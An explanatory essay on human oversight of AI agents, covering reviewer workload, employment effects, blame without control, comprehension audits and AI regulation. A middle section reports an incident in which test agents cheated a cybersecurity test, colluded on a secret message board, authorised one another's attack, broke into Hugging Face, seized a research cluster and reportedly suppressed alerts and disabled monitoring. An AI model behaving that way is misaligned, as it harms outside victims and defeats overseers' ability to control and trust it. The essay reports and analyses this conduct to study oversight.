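Supervising agents can be hectic as well as dull. Julian Togelius, a professor quoted in NYU's *Google Developers Find That with AI, Judgment Is More Important Than JavaScript*, says of managing several agents, "Suddenly you're not really in control of your own time." This is one person's remark, but arithmetic makes it plausible. If an engineer runs six agents and each needs her attention every half hour, she gets a request every five minutes on average. If each request takes four minutes, she has about a minute free between them, and she can't choose when it comes.

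The amount of code to read grows too. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. At five seconds a line, 15,000 lines take about 21 hours to read, more than half a working week. It isn't surprising if people stop reading, or if they have days when they no longer know what they have been doing, like one Anthropic employee whom Bodkin and colleagues quote.

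Students in Balepur's experiment had the opposite experience. Several said the agent left them with almost nothing to think about. They had one agent and one small task. The same tool can probably make a job easier or more exhausting, depending on how many agents an employer expects one person to run.

### When does cheaper output create more work for people?

If each person can direct ten times as much work, companies might employ a tenth as many people, or keep the same number and give them ten times as much to direct. The outcome depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls (the elasticity of demand). Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same point about AI and employment.

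Suppose each person produces *a* times as much, the price falls in proportion, and demand has a constant elasticity *e*. Customers then buy *a*^*e* times as much, and the number of people needed changes by a factor of

*a*^*e* / *a* = *a*^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity | People needed if each produces twice as much | People needed if each produces ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% fewer | 68% fewer |
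| 1 | The same number | The same number |
| 1.5 | 41% more | About three times as many |

Demand is inelastic when customers already have most of what they want. The shop needs one checkout page, and it won't order ten even though each now costs a tenth as much. Demand is elastic when high prices have kept people from buying something useful. The shop may have wanted a program that predicts how many gift cards it will sell in December, but couldn't afford an engineer to write one.

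Software has examples of both. Nobody would have paid a person to make the 800 fixes Claude made at Anthropic, and somebody still had to oversee that work. In the app stores, however, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use, which suggests that demand for these apps isn't growing nearly as fast as the supply.

The formula assumes that the work still needs people in a fixed proportion. If agents learn to direct other agents, *a* keeps rising, and an elasticity below 1 then leads to very few jobs. Even with elastic demand, employment disappears once the work needs no human direction. The calculation also assumes that customers get the full saving. If AI processing is expensive or companies keep the difference as profit, prices fall less and demand grows less.

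Pay can move differently from the number of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Autor and Thompson, which found that the effect on pay depends on which tasks in an occupation are automated. If they are the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they may earn more. If they are the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay may fall. So far, the payroll data show little change in base pay in exposed jobs, but they leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of those jobs.

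Extra demand for people who direct agents wouldn't necessarily help beginners. In the payroll data, employment rose for workers over 40 in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, but there was no clear gain for those under 26. Companies could run short of experienced reviewers while graduates who might have become reviewers can't get their first job.

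## Who understands and answers for the work when people step back?

A company that runs short of experienced reviewers still needs someone to sign off on its agents' work. When people wrote software by hand, the person who approved a change usually understood it, could stop it and would answer for it if it went wrong. When agents write the software, one person can easily meet only some of these conditions.

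Suppose the online shop's engineer approves an agent's fix for the double charges on a Friday because its tests pass, without knowing that it contains the ten-minute rule. Over the weekend, other agents build a refund tool and a fraud check that rely on the rule. On Monday, customers complain about refused gift-card orders. She finds the rule and could switch it off, but she doesn't know what that would do to refunds, so she leaves it running while an agent investigates. The shop may have to compensate customers, and the head of payments wants to know why she approved the change. She gets the blame for approving a change she never understood, and her power to stop it is of little use without that understanding.

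*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention, and treats knowing what an intervention would probably do as part of monitoring. That fits the engineer's problem, since she has a working switch but still can't intervene sensibly. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI agents. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs.

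### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the engineer's position, who takes the blame when an automated system fails although she had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the system's reputation.

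One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged that night. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that the attention to those mistakes hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

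Elish sees the same risk for the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, and the driver faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote. A reviewer who watches agents write payment code has much the same job, though less is at stake.

Blaming a person for AI-generated work is fair only if they understand enough of it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a minimum called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Someone above this threshold can find faults in plausible-looking output, work out the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to halt the work or call for help. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. A person below the threshold can still click "approve",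 which Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight".

The threshold is lower than the skill needed to do the work by hand. A software engineer could forget the details of a programming language and still meet it, as long as she knew what must always be true of the program and how it might fail. At the shop, she would need to know that two identical orders can both be genuine. Lin and colleagues want companies to test this understanding without AI help, for example by planting a bug and asking the engineer to diagnose it. If people in a role can't meet the threshold, the company should redesign the system, change the role or give the responsibility to someone who has real control.

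That last recommendation is the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives companies a reason not to appoint a reviewer merely to have someone to blame. The threshold is more speculative. Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls far enough, but their position paper reports no experiment that locates such a point. Oversight might just as well decline gradually, with reviewers missing a few more faults for each detail they no longer understand. A company would then have to decide for itself how much understanding to require of a reviewer.

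### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a very difficult cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

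No person told the agents to do this. They were trying to pass the test by cheating, and kept looking for ways to make the cheating count. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the effort was pointless, because the company's scoring did not include the check the agents were trying to satisfy. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation, so the attack had an approval step that involved no person.

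People at OpenAI saw parts of what was happening long before they understood it. The table combines the company's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
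| 27 June | Used the board to move through OpenAI's network | On-call staff traced an alert to the agents and decided that the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | Knocked out a shared internal service, then set up a new board | The security team repaired the service, which happened to wipe the old board, and testing resumed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, began stopping the test and connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

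OpenAI discovered its own part in the break-in about nine days after it began and about eight weeks after the first warning signs. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and found they already had been.

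The on-call staff in June had the power to stop the test and information that should have worried them, but they misjudged what it meant. The people who led the response in July did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it in use in May. So some people at OpenAI had part of the necessary understanding, but the people making the decisions lacked it. This is easier to see in hindsight, and an on-call engineer may see many alerts that turn out to be harmless.

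Most of what outsiders know about these missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. But Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and June and the discovery on 19 July.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training and changed its rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure about a severe alert, so a confused reviewer does less harm.

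Thirty minutes is still a long time for agents that set one another six-minute deadlines. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing, and eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring partly from what it learned in this incident, so the next one will be a harder test.

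The company, rather than the people on call, has so far faced the legal consequences. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from those the state considers risky. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

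Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law, and any penalty would depend on how it counts violations. If each of the 700 agents counted as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million of them, the total would be $2.5 billion.

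### What the law asks of the person in charge

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, and products such as medical devices. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, and can override or stop them. This goes further than requiring a person to approve each decision.

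Article 14 doesn't say how much understanding is enough, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. A bank employee who oversees a lending system might know only that it sometimes treats self-employed people unfairly, or she might also be able to explain why it refused a particular baker. The first kind of understanding is far easier to teach, and a company could reasonably argue that it satisfies Article 14.

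The requirement doesn't apply yet, either. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and a year later for products such as medical devices. A law that entered into force in July moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI systems could outperform the best human AI researchers before anyone has to comply.

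California's 2026 rule on firing is narrower and easier to apply. It bans employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. How much this protects workers depends on what the person involved does. If software recommends 50 dismissals and a manager has four hours to review them, she has less than five minutes for each. She may catch an obvious mistake, such as a warning that belongs in someone else's file, but she would have little time to investigate whether the software had judged a worker fairly.

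Both rules protect people whom an AI system's decision affects directly, such as a job applicant or an employee. They do little about AI that a company uses internally to build software or other AI models. Writing a shop's payment code isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, even though a bad rule in that code can refuse thousands of orders. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research and OpenAI never meant to release it, so rules that take effect at public release would have come too late.

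Voluntary standards leave a similar gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but certification is based on whether a company has suitable processes, not whether its staff understand their own systems. Some older industries do examine people. American nuclear operators, for example, have to demonstrate their knowledge to get the licence they need. But the principles of a reactor are well established, whereas nobody can yet fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does.

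### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies, similar to the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors, who work inside the company for months, choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram.

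In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after approving the work. No one person needs to know everything, but each important part needs at least one person who understands it. The auditors expect deep knowledge of the design, the code and the process, and a good grasp of the results. They don't ask staff to explain model behaviour that no one in the field can explain.

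The team then passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. If it fails, the company can't release or use anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release. A team can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for a poor result. The audit therefore links understanding the work to the power to stop it, a power the shop's engineer lacked.

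Auditing everything would be impossible, so Bodkin and colleagues rely on sampling. If a fraction *f* of the company's contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If *f* is 25%, the chance that all 17 audits pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%, so the auditors have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number for a large company, and one failure is meant to trigger closer scrutiny.

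The 99% assumes that auditors always recognise a failure. If they recognise only half, perhaps because a fluent engineer persuades them to pass her, the chance falls to about 90%, and it takes 35 audits to get back to 99%. A company could also overstate what 17 passes in a row prove. Even with perfect auditors, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence.

Early July was an unusually good time for such an audit at OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues expect a team to know about anomalies in its work, so an auditor could have asked what caused the outage on 4 July and why it wouldn't happen again. That question might have led people who didn't know about the message board to discover it. But the auditors would have had only about a week to choose that test from everything else at OpenAI. Audits are better suited to finding out that a company is losing track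 of its work than to catching a particular attack.

Auditors need to be about as expert as the people they question, and few such people are independent of the AI companies. An audit firm that depends on one company for access also has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues suggest rotating auditors, putting a review board above them and eventually making audits mandatory, with auditors the company can't choose. Audits could also create new moral crumple zones, where engineers take the blame for not understanding work their managers rushed. Making the whole team answer and keeping the result out of performance reviews should help, if managers really do ignore it.

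No company has tried the method. The proposal's example audits are fictional, and a Claude model drafted them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits with two full-time auditors, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's. They concede that if the pilot finds few gaps, nobody will know whether the staff understand their work well or the audits are bad at detecting ignorance.

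A pilot could reduce that uncertainty by including some impostors. The company could give engineers a day to read up on a project they had never worked on, then send them to the meeting as the project's authors without telling the auditors. If the impostors passed as often as real authors, the company would learn very little from a pass.

### Do people understand what they already rely on?

If people had to understand everything they approve, much of ordinary life would be impossible. The shop's owner doesn't know how her bank processes cards, and her engineer has probably never read the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Chan and colleagues use a similar comparison to show how automation could help oversight. Higher-level programming languages let people write far more complex software that still does roughly what they intend, even though compiler bugs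 occasionally cause subtle problems.

But millions of programmers use the same compiler, so many people have a chance to notice any fault in it. An agent may write a different ten-minute rule for each shop, leaving each shop's customers to discover the faults in their own rule. A supplier such as the bank also has staff who understand its system and a contract that makes it answer for mistakes. The owner doesn't need to understand the system because the bank's staff do. If the bank's engineers have also stopped reading their agents' code, she is relying on a system that nobody understands.

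A better argument for automated checks is that they may protect people more than a nominal human check does. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive records of their work and that a company can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff.

The Hugging Face incident supports this argument in part. On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it normally puts around its public models could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in the same kind of test. In July, it had used neither these protections nor the monitors it already ran on much of its other work. They would probably have helped more than another human approver.

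Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone has made a strong case that it is safe. That seems too strict for most software, since human review couldn't meet that standard either. But automated checks protect people only if someone knows what they cover and when they are switched on. The failure at OpenAI lay partly in a decision about which safeguards a test needed. A company might therefore let its staff stop reading most of the code and instead test their knowledge of the checks, asking what each one would miss and who would notice if it stopped working.

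### If institutions no longer need people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry about control from single companies to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can also vote and choose what to buy, but their labour gives them influence even when nobody consults them. If AI replaces that labour, institutions could gradually stop serving people without any AI system seizing power.

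This influence is easy to overlook at the shop. If the owner decided to withhold refunds owed to customers, her staff might argue, stall or tell a newspaper. If agents did the work, she wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. Agents can refuse too, and some at OpenAI declined to join the attack. But whoever trains and chooses the agents has a lot of control over what they will refuse.

AI companies may be among the first places where this matters. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer human researchers, a handful of people could decide, with few checks on their power, whether to build and release dangerous systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in different areas to reinforce one another, and they think the result could eventually be irreversible. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the laws they obtain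 can make human workers even less necessary.

People can have influence without working. Pensioners vote in large numbers and governments take care not to offend them, but their countries still depend on the work and taxes of younger people. Shareholders control companies they don't work for. Ownership is very unequal, though, so it would protect some people much better than others.

Countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Their governments need less from their citizens, and many political scientists believe this makes the countries less democratic. Norway is a prominent exception, but it was a well-established democracy before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its taxpayers, but are harder to build afterwards.

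Another reply is that AI systems that reliably do what people want would help them defend their interests. A voter could have an agent read every budget, and the shop's customers could have agents chase each missing refund. This could help a great deal, but it doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't require disobedient AI. Even if every agent obeyed its owner, competition could still push companies to replace their staff and governments to favour the companies that pay most of the tax.

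The argument also depends on institutions no longer needing human labour, which hasn't happened. Total employment rose even in the payroll data that show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI. If people remain useful for decades, as the slower forecasts imply, governments will have time to adapt. Otherwise, workers will lose the ability to pressure employers by refusing to work, so they have a reason to bargain for other protections while strikes are still effective.
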